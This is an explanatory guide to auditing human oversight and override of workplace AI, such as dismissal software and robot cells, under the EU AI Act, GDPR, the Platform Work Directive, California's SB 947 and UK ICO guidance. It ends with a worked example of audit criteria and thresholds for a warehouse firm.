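# Auditing human oversight and override of AI systems in workplaces

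## What human oversight and override mean at work

Human oversight of AI at work means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and intervene in its operation. Overriding the system means replacing its output with a human decision. Employers use AI to sort job applications, allot shifts, score performance and run machinery, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have responded by requiring employers to keep people in charge of at least some of those uses. An audit checks whether an organisation meets such duties. The auditor, who should be independent of whoever runs the system, starts from a set of criteria. These are statements precise enough for two auditors with the same evidence to agree whether the organisation meets them. The auditor then gathers evidence and judges how far it shows that the organisation meets the criteria.

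A warehouse company might use software that reads timecards and recommends employees for dismissal, with a personnel manager who must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), the output marks an employee on protected leave as chronically absent. The timecards alone may not reveal the mistake, since a day of protected leave can look like any other missed day, so the manager has to check the personnel file. In principle she has time to do so. If she gets it wrong, the company can still reinstate the employee some weeks later, but the employee will have spent those weeks out of work.

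Oversight works differently in a robot cell, a fenced area of a factory floor where, for example, an AI-guided arm picks up metal parts and welds them. Nobody approves each movement. An operator stands at the fence within reach of a stop button and has perhaps a second to press it when something looks wrong. He doesn't need to know why the arm swung the wrong way, but the button has to bring the arm to a safe state, meaning a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm. If the arm drops a heavy part when the power cuts out, it has stopped without reaching a safe state.

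### Basic terms

The dismissal software has a human in the loop, which means that no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. The robot cell has a human on the loop, because the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human in command decides whether and when a system runs at all, as do the executives who chose to install these systems and could withdraw them. A person can be in or on the loop without having that power. The personnel manager, for example, may be free to reject any recommendation but have no say in whether the company keeps the software.

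All three labels describe the formal arrangement, so a manager who approves forty dismissals in one morning without opening a file is by definition in the loop.

The terms "override", "disregard", "reverse" and "stop" are often used loosely, but they need separate meanings here because a system can permit one of these actions and block another. The manager *overrides* the software when she keeps an employee whom it recommended for dismissal. She *disregards* it when she decides from the personnel file without using the recommendation. She *reverses* a dismissal when she reinstates the employee after it has gone through. The operator at the fence *stops* the robot. An override button on the manager's screen doesn't show whether anyone can reverse a dismissal once payroll has acted on it.

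Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is the main reason to doubt that a person's presence amounts to oversight. A manager who has seen a hundred sensible recommendations will tend to approve the next one without checking it, and an operator whose robot has run for a year without a fault may not be watching when one occurs.

An overseer is someone whose job includes overseeing an AI system or reviewing its outputs, like the personnel manager. The employee whose timecards the software reads is subject to the system but does not oversee it. The manager needs information, time and the authority to disagree, while the employee needs to know that the software exists, to be given reasons for decisions, and to have somewhere to take a complaint. An auditor who interviews only managers can find the arrangements excellent and miss that no dismissed employee ever learned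 how to contest a decision.

Sometimes the same person both oversees a system and is affected by one. The robot operator oversees the cell and is also the person the arm could hit. The personnel manager oversees one system but is subject to another if the company scores her on how many reviews she completes an hour or how often she departs from the recommendations. Either score gives her an incentive to agree with the recommendations.

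The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also distinguishes providers from deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that buys dismissal software is normally a deployer, but it can become a provider unintentionally. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists routes that include using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose and building an agent to sift CVs or manage performance. A personnel department that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank staff may therefore take on design duties that would otherwise fall to a software company.

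### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as employment or the management of workers. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Dismissal software falls under Annex III. The robot cell could be high-risk only as a product under Annex I.

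Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), dated 19 May, putting a manager at the end of the process does not take software out of the high-risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) summarises the reasoning in the section on human involvement: classification depends on the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system, neither of which changes when a person is involved, and the Act requires human oversight of systems already in that class. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* concludes that a tool may be high-risk where it materially influences employment decisions, even if a human makes the final one. The reasoning seems right, because otherwise a manager's approval would exempt the system from the rules meant to ensure that she could withhold that approval.

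Whether a person has already made an assessment before a tool runs can still matter, because Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, the exemption covers tools that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work. But it never applies to systems that profile people, and evaluating individual employees from their attendance records would be hard to describe as anything but profiling.

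The European Commission notes in the accompanying statement of general principles that its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026. No final version has appeared in news coverage since, so the wording could still change for employers who rely on the draft.

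### What the Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Under paragraph 4, in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026 that the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that overseers can do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
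- stay aware of automation bias, above all where the system informs or recommends decisions that people then take;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- choose in a given case to leave the system unused, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

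The two workplace cases depend on different parts of this list. The personnel manager mainly needs to be able to interpret the output, for example to know whether "chronic absence" means twelve missed shifts or a statistical resemblance to people who were dismissed before. The operator at the robot cell needs to interpret very little, but his stop button has to work every time. A stop function also matters for dismissal software. If a faulty update starts to mark everyone on parental leave as absent, somebody has to be able to halt the tool at every site at once, and that person is probably not the manager reading one recommendation.

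Article 14 leaves much for an auditor to decide. The provider must make the five things possible "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The article does not set how often an overseer should catch a faulty output. It requires only awareness of automation bias, and a manager can be aware of the bias and still show it. It also does not require a second opinion on a dismissal. The Act's rule that two competent people must separately verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, with exceptions for policing and border control.

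The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and only identifies others, leaving the deployer to put them into practice. Measures left to the deployer can look sound in design but fail in use. For example, a vendor's manual might call for a trained reviewer with access to personnel files, but the customer might give the task to a temporary clerk without access.

Article 26(2), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, gives deployers their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These four requirements need to be checked separately, since a manager may have completed the training but lack the authority to refuse a recommendation that a regional director favours. "Support" presumably includes time, though the article does not mention hours or caseloads. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own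 staff and resources when carrying out the provider's measures.

The article also requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, so far as they control them, generally for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. In the terms used above, that duty belongs to the human in command.

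An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and a deployer must tell individuals when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. These duties give people subject to the system, such as a dismissed warehouse employee, a right to know about its use but no power to override it.

### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By that update, only one harmonised standard for AI systems had been published, on quality management at providers.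 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties.

Article 14 should apply to new dismissal software from December 2027. Older software may be exempt for longer, because under the Act's transitional rule, a system on the market before the cut-off comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An auditor therefore needs the product's release history before deciding which criteria apply.

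The robot cell's legal position is less settled. ITPro reported in May 2026, before the amending law was final, that the August 2028 date would cover robotics and industrial machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties that date to products under section A of Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes a duty on the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, specifying which high-risk systems the product route covers. Until this is clear, it would be rash to assume that Article 14 applies directly to the cell, though its stop button has to satisfy machinery-safety law either way.

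The AI Act also sets only minimum protections for workers. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and it allows collective agreements that do the same. A works agreement could give the warehouse employees a right to a second reviewer, and an auditor would then have a criterion that is not in Article 14.

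### Data protection and platform work

An older duty already applies to dismissal software. As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as dismissal does. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer relying on contract or consent must at least let the employee obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

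Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions, whether or not the software behind them is high-risk. It does not protect the operator of a welding robot, because the robot makes no decision about the operator in the legal sense. Its weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can argue that a manager's approval takes a dismissal outside the article, so regulators have developed tests of whether a person's involvement is meaningful.

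The EU Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. Most of its rules on algorithmic management protect the genuinely self-employed as well as employees, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The directive treats human oversight and human review as separate duties.

Oversight under the directive covers the system as a whole. Platforms must evaluate the impact of individual automated decisions regularly, at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. If an evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of rights, the platform must fix the system or stop using it. Platforms also need enough staff with the competence and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects those staff from dismissal and other adverse treatment. That protection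 addresses the problem of the manager whose employer scores her on agreement with the system. Article 26(2) of the AI Act has no express counterpart.

Human review begins with an individual case. A courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must name a person the courier can contact. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision breached the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation. Under a separate human-in-the-loop requirement, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, whether or not the courier complains.

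Deadlines of two weeks and two years are much easier to audit than the words "appropriate and proportionate". But a directive has to pass into national law before auditors can rely on its deadlines, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to do that. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that as of late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so and most governments were set to miss the date; eight, including Germany, had not even published draft legislation. On 2 December the Commission urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times. An auditor of a delivery platform in Berlin therefore has the directive's text to work from but no German law implementing it yet.

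### California's SB 947

California has a law on something very close to the warehouse case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its rules on human review cover only discipline and termination. It also bars employers from using automated decision systems to break labour, safety or civil-rights law, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict and take adverse action against workers for exercising their legal rights, and these bans are not limited to discipline and termination. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that a bill of the same name, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and protected independent contractors too.

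The final text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. When the employer informs the employee of the decision, it must also give written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the output.

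The statute is weakest on what the reviewer must examine. She may corroborate the output with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS is the statute's abbreviation for the system) or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or witness interviews. On its face, this "or" lets her rely on the input data alone. A reviewer could compare the output with the timecards that produced it, see that they record the absences, and confirm the dismissal of someone on protected leave. If she opened the personnel file, she would find the error and the employer would have to drop the output, but the statute doesn't appear to require her to open it. It also lacks an equivalent of the AI Act's requirement that the reviewer have competence, training and authority.

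The statute also does not define "primarily relies". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) expects litigation to test this gap. An employer that can describe the software as one input among several owes neither corroboration nor notice, and the employee will have limited material for disputing that description. The bill's history on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have entitled workers to a copy of their own data from the last twelve months that the system had used. The final version instead gives them a "meaningful, objective description" of that data.

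The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Workers cannot sue under the act themselves, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a release from the bill's author. A union may waive the act in a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly and includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

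The rule on burden of proof may matter more to auditors than the penalty. In a case about reliance or corroboration, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the review and notice rules. Both will be hard to prove for an employer with no record of what its reviewer examined or of what evidence would have led her to say no.

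## From a general commitment to a criterion that can be checked

An employer can show that its reviewer examined the right things only if someone decided beforehand what the reviewer should examine. The laws leave part of that decision open, and the broader public commitments to human oversight leave nearly all of it open.

The *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022) declares that technology "should serve and benefit all people living in the EU" and commits the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission to ensuring that "human oversight is guaranteed in important decisions affecting workers". A dismissal is surely an important decision, but the text doesn't specify whether a written warning or a changed shift is one too, or what a guarantee of oversight consists of. According to its preamble, the Declaration has a "declaratory nature" and does not affect the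 content of legal rules, so it adds nothing to a dismissed employee's legal rights.

The European Social Partners (2020), which are the employers' organisations BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP and the trade union confederation ETUC, had already agreed on a "human in control principle" for AI at work. Their framework agreement on digitalisation calls for a guarantee of human control over machines and AI in the workplace, but it does not define control, and it lists following the principle among "measures to be considered". It is more specific about AI used in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, where an affected worker can request human intervention, contest the decision, or both. The signatories gave their member organisations three years to implement the agreement and asked them to report on progress each year. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, describes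 these reports as an overview of initiatives and results in each member state. Reports at that level can't show whether anyone at a particular warehouse can refuse a dismissal.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised May 2024) comes closer to naming things an auditor could look for. It calls on everyone who develops or deploys AI to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". People should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Those who deploy AI should keep its processes and decisions traceable, and give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and it qualifies several of these points with phrases such as "as appropriate".

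Political texts lack test procedures, and they should not be expected to include them. But when a company copies their language into its own policy, an auditor has to work out what the company has promised to do.

### Steps from a commitment to evidence

Take the promise that "human oversight is guaranteed", and the employee on protected leave whom the software marks as chronically absent. An auditor can get from one to the other in five steps:

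1. Name the harm that oversight should prevent. Here, an employee loses her job over absences that were lawful leave.
2. Work out what a person must be able to do to prevent it. The reviewer has to be able to find out that the absences were leave, and to block the dismissal.
3. Write the criterion. Before approving a dismissal, the reviewer compares every absence that the software counted with the employee's leave record.
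4. Set a threshold, the level of performance at which the organisation meets the criterion. For dismissals it might be every case, without exception.
5. Choose evidence that could prove the organisation wrong. Access logs matched to dismissal dates would reveal any dismissal for which nobody opened the leave record.

Naming the harm takes the most judgement, because the other steps follow from it. If a company decided that the harm was the indignity of being fired by a machine, it would ask managers to deliver the news in person, and they could all do so kindly while dismissing people on protected leave. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also start from the objective. They take it to be mitigating risk, which matches Article 14 of the AI Act, and acknowledge that someone who put accuracy, autonomy or accountability first might define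 effective oversight differently.

An auditor should also work backwards from the criterion and ask whether the company could meet it while the harm still occurs. Here it could, because a reviewer might open the leave record, glance at it and approve the dismissal anyway, and the access log would still meet the criterion. The auditor therefore also needs a criterion for results, such as how many wrong recommendations the reviewers catch.

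The threshold for the robot cell comes largely from physics. Suppose the arm can hit a person 1.2 seconds after it leaves its planned path, and takes 0.4 seconds to stop once someone presses the stop button. The operator then has 0.8 seconds to notice the fault and press the button. If trials show that operators usually take longer, training will not make the button an adequate safeguard, and the cell needs a sensor that stops the arm automatically.

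### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Auditors most need a theory for the second step, working out what a person must be able to do. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, she knows about both the risk and the action, she can carry the action out, and she wants to.

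Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can override or disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or a decision that nobody in the workplace acts on, doesn't count. For dismissal software, this means that a recommendation the reviewer has rejected must have no effect on the employee. An auditor can test this by having a reviewer reject a dummy case and checking whether it still reaches payroll.

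Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation to achieve the objective. The overseer must know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) covers understanding a system's output but never mentions its input, which can matter just as much. The protected-leave case is an example. A criterion on epistemic access should therefore require that, before deciding, the reviewer consult the records that could prove the recommendation wrong.

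The order in which a reviewer sees information may matter as well. Someone who sees a risk score first tends to notice the facts that agree with it, an effect known as anchoring. A stricter criterion would require the reviewer to write down a provisional view before seeing the software's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think through a case themselves partly countered the effect, but also made them less willing to accept the system.

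Self-control, in their sense, means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through. Boredom or severe lack of sleep can take it away. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the job itself makes oversight ineffective. Reflexes count as self-control, so an operator who hits the stop button without thinking has still exercised it. A suitable criterion for the reviewer of dismissals limits how many cases she handles in a day. The criterion for the operator at the fence might limit how long he watches the robot before someone relieves him.

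Fitting intentions are the hardest to audit. The overseer must intend to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, and he overrides often, but his oversight is worse than none. An auditor can't inspect intentions directly, so has to look at what the employer rewards and punishes. The resulting criterion is that no part of a reviewer's pay, targets or appraisal depends on how often she agrees with the software.

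Paperwork can also discourage overrides. According to Sterz and colleagues, accountability may make overseers more attentive, but those who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because they doubt they could justify changing it. An employer that wants written reasons should therefore ask for them on approvals as well as rejections, and at similar length. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, applies the same four conditions to the design of oversight jobs. It concludes that motivating, satisfying work could make appropriate intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests or ill will from overseeing badly.

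On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so the theory can be summarized as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." A manager who approved a wrongful dismissal without any access to the leave records was not an effective overseer, but she wasn't morally responsible for failing to prevent the dismissal either. The audit finding should therefore concern the employer who gave her the task. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this notion of responsibility directly to law, where definitions vary.

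Some experimental evidence supports linking power with knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how knowledgeable participants felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, if reviewers tell an auditor that they don't really understand the software, the auditor has reason to check, before prescribing more training, whether they have any real power to reject its recommendations.

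Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not set thresholds for how much is enough in a given setting. They leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because a stop button and an admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and power. They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from intervention options to time pressure, but note that linking some of these to the four conditions would take considerable empirical research. An auditor can use the list to decide where to look, but not as proof that a well-designed job, for example, produces attentive reviewers.

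### How regulators define meaningful involvement

Data protection authorities have had to decide the narrower question of when a person has done enough for a decision to count as not purely automated. Their answers share a surprising amount with the four conditions.

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR, together with its own guidance. According to the summary, reviewers have to be actively involved and have real influence on the decision, including the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation. They also have to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and should not "routinely" apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records the ICO's further advice that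 employers should train reviewers to be sceptical of the output, give them a sense of how often the system could be wrong, and make them confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it. The last point is about as close as a regulator comes to a criterion on fitting intentions, for which Sterz and colleagues found little direct equivalent in the AI Act.

The same EU guidelines cover human intervention after an automated decision, when someone asks for a review. As the ICO quotes them, the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". An auditor should distinguish this intervention, such as an appeals officer reconsidering a dismissal, from involvement in the original decision, such as a personnel manager approving the dismissal, because a company may have a good appeals officer and a manager who approves every dismissal.

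The UK has since written the idea into statute. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), changes that took effect on 5 February 2026 define a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, applies that definition to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The ICO published the draft for consultation on 31 March 2026 and plans to base a statutory code of practice on the guidance.

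The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment processes in which a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision passes the test for meaningful involvement, so an auditor who looks just at the people hired would reach the wrong conclusion. Dismissal software creates the opposite risk. A reviewer is likely to have studied the cases she rejected, so the auditor needs to sample the ones she approved.

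In the ICO's view, UK law lets employers use such tools with or without consistent meaningful human involvement, but employers who go without it must provide safeguards. People affected must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Employers therefore have a reason to describe a quick click as a meaningful review. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, raised a similar concern in its comments on ICO draft guidance, warning of a "massive loophole" in which a person presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. Read strictly, the rules leave no such loophole, because pressing a button is not meaningful involvement. But the employer is usually the first to classify its own process, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement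 inconsistently.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which are separate from SB 947, set three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The second requirement is stricter than the corroboration rule in SB 947. Leave records are relevant to a dismissal for absence, so a reviewer who ignored them would not count as involved under the privacy regulations.

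The EU, UK and Californian definitions all require a reviewer to have authority and competence and to actually examine the case. None specifies how long the examination should take or how many errors it should catch.

### The draft European standard

Technical standards usually provide such detail. Until they are ready, national authorities have filled some of the gap. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, published a guide that turns each paragraph of Article 14 into practical measures. On automation bias, it recommends training and a "forced error mode", in which the system produces mistakes to test whether its users notice. Someone still has to decide how many of those mistakes a user must catch, and the guide is not legally binding. It recommends the same general measure, a governance arrangement with a human in or on the loop, for two separate duties, the freedom to override an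 output and the ability to stop the system.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, divides these things more finely. It is part 3 of a series on trustworthy AI. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and set 7 October as the deadline for public comments (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). AESIA's guide of December 2025 still listed human oversight under part 1, together with logging and transparency, so the committee seems to have given the subject its own document since then.

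The table of contents that DIN has published breaks human oversight down as follows:

| Matter | Headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention; overload and conflict; review of oversight assignments |
| Types of measure | Retrospective review; alert-triggered intervention; continuous monitoring |
| Automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
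| Intervention functions | Disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition |

The separate heading for testing goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires. The heading doesn't show whether the test uses planted errors or a questionnaire, or whether anyone can fail it. A requirement for each of the four intervention functions would reveal when a product offers an override but no way to reverse a dismissal. The heading on infeasibility suits the robot cell, where the operator may not have enough time to intervene.

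Another heading covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. Its subsection on "limitations on residual risk" is relevant to the case of the temporary clerk.

For now, an auditor can borrow this division of the subject but can't certify anyone against it. Sterz and colleagues explain that compliance with even a finished standard would create only a presumption of conformity, and that a court would still have to examine whether the oversight in a given case was effective. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a separate project, ISO/IEC 42105, for guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Auditors should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue before citing it. Because it is guidance, it gives recommendations rather than the requirements a certifiable standard would contain.

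### A warehouse firm with four reviewers

In this invented example, a firm runs several warehouses, and its staff handbook promises that "technology serves our people". Its software recommends 1,000 disciplinary measures a month, of which 960 are warnings and 40 are dismissals. Four reviewers share these recommendations, so each handles about 250 a month.

If the handbook's sentence is read as a promise about discipline, it should at least mean that nobody receives a warning or loses a job because of a software mistake, and that the firm puts things right if someone does. Of the six criteria that follow, the first four correspond to the four conditions for an effective overseer, the fifth tests whether those conditions produce results, and the sixth concerns the employees.

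| Criterion | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A recommendation has no effect on an employee unless a reviewer has approved it | No exceptions | Dummy cases that reviewers reject; a month of decisions matched with payroll and personnel files |
| 2. The reviewer opens the leave record and personnel file before approving | All dismissals, 98% of warnings | Access logs matched with the time of each decision |
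| 3. Reviewers have enough time and do not review for too long | An average of 15 minutes a case; at most 20 cases a day for each reviewer | Timed trial reviews, rosters and logs |
| 4. The firm does not reward agreement with the software | No target, bonus or appraisal based on agreement or speed; equal written reasons for approving and rejecting | Bonus rules, appraisal forms and private interviews with reviewers |
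| 5. Reviewers catch wrong recommendations | At least 90% | Planted errors |
| 6. Employees can contest a decision and have it corrected | Written reasons with every decision; a reply within two weeks; correction within two more | Appeal files matched with payroll; interviews with employees, including some who never appealed |

We can set the threshold for the first criterion without research. If even one dismissal takes effect without a reviewer's approval, the firm does not have a human in the loop in the sense defined earlier, regardless of its stated policy.

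The second criterion combines a factual claim with a choice. The firm can check whether reviewers need the leave record by collecting past mistakes and seeing which document would have exposed each one. The 98% figure is a choice to accept that about 19 employees a month may receive a warning without anyone having looked at their file, and a union might reasonably ask why those employees deserve less care.

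The 15-minute threshold has the strongest evidence behind it of all the thresholds. The firm would set it by timing its reviewers on a sample of cases, with every record available and no queue waiting. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 cases take 250 hours a month. If each of the four reviewers spends one 7.5-hour day a week on this work, they have 130 hours a month between them. That allows just under 8 minutes a case, with each reviewer handling about 58 cases a day. The firm therefore fails the third criterion, which can be established without observing any reviews. To meet it, the firm can nearly double total reviewing hours or cut the number of recommendations to 520 a month.

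The limit of 20 cases a day has weaker support. Reviewing 20 cases takes five hours, which is a guess at how long people can concentrate on such work. The firm could measure this instead by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in the day.

The fourth criterion is mostly a value choice, but it is easy to adopt. The ICO's advice that reviewers should not fear a penalty supports it, as does the protection the EU Platform Work Directive gives staff who override automated decisions. Sterz and colleagues' argument about conflicting roles and intentions is conceptual, and neither it nor the legal texts measure how much a bonus for agreement changes what reviewers do.

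The 90% in the fifth criterion looks like a scientific figure but depends on how much harm the firm is willing to accept. The number of wrong decisions that get past the reviewers each month is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of recommendations, e the share of them that are wrong and c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The firm can estimate e by having someone recheck a random sample against complete records. If 5% are wrong, there are 50 wrong recommendations a month, and reviewers who catch 90% of them let 5 through. Over a year that is 60 unjustified measures, including two or three dismissals.

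A firm that would tolerate no more than two missed errors a month needs its reviewers to catch 96% of wrong recommendations. If better software cut the share of wrong recommendations to 1%, catching 80% of them would keep the firm within the same limit. But reviewers might find even 80% hard to reach. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, so people who see fewer mistakes may also miss a larger share of them.

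The firm could also have a second person review the 40 dismissals, but not the warnings, which would take another ten hours a month. If the second reviewer also caught 90% of errors, and missed them independently of the first, about one wrongful dismissal would get through every four years. Their misses probably wouldn't be independent, since both reviewers read the same recommendation and work from the same records. They would be closer to independent if the second reviewer didn't see the first one's decision or the software's recommendation.

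The criterion must also specify how many errors to plant, so that two auditors would agree on whether the firm has reached 90%. If reviewers catch all 29 of 29 planted errors, an auditor can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is above 90%. If they miss one, the auditor needs 46 planted errors to reach the same conclusion. This assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones and that the four reviewers are equally good. To check each reviewer separately, the firm would need at least 116 planted errors, 29 for each.

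The deadlines in the sixth criterion come from the Platform Work Directive, which wouldn't cover this firm's ordinary warehouse staff. The two-week deadline was a legislative compromise for couriers and drivers. No evidence shows that it is better than one week, and the extra week matters a lot to someone without wages.

The firm can find out how long a careful review takes, how often the software is wrong and which records reveal its mistakes. How many wrongful warnings are acceptable and how long an employee should wait for an answer are judgments, and the people who bear the consequences have a claim to help make them. The European social partners' agreement describes a suitable procedure, in which employers and workers' representatives jointly map the risks, agree on measures and monitor the results. Workers' representatives might also object that the table covers only discipline, while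 "serves our people" suggests something about the quality of the work itself, which is harder to turn into a criterion.

Thresholds should be set before the test. An auditor can ask for the dated document in which the firm adopted each one, because a 90% threshold first recorded after reviewers scored 91% can hardly count as a standard they had to meet.

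## Documents, checklists and certificates

Most audits start with documents. They cost little to collect and show what oversight an organisation has arranged, or at least what it claims to have arranged.

The provider of an AI system writes two of the main documents, the instructions for use and the technical documentation. The instructions go to the deployer, and Article 13 of the AI Act requires them to describe the human oversight measures. For the dismissal software, an auditor would check them for the meaning of "chronic absence", the records a reviewer needs and the way to halt the tool. The technical documentation is longer, and the provider keeps it for the authorities. Mondaq's *AESIA's Guides to Support Compliance with the European Artificial Intelligence Act* lists some of its minimum contents, including the system's intended purpose, its version and how it interacts with other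 software. Annex IV of the Act also requires an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, as well as dated and signed test reports. Smaller firms may write less, since the amending law of July 2026 simplifies their documentation duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An employer has no general right to see the technical documentation, so an auditor working for the employer may have only the instructions.

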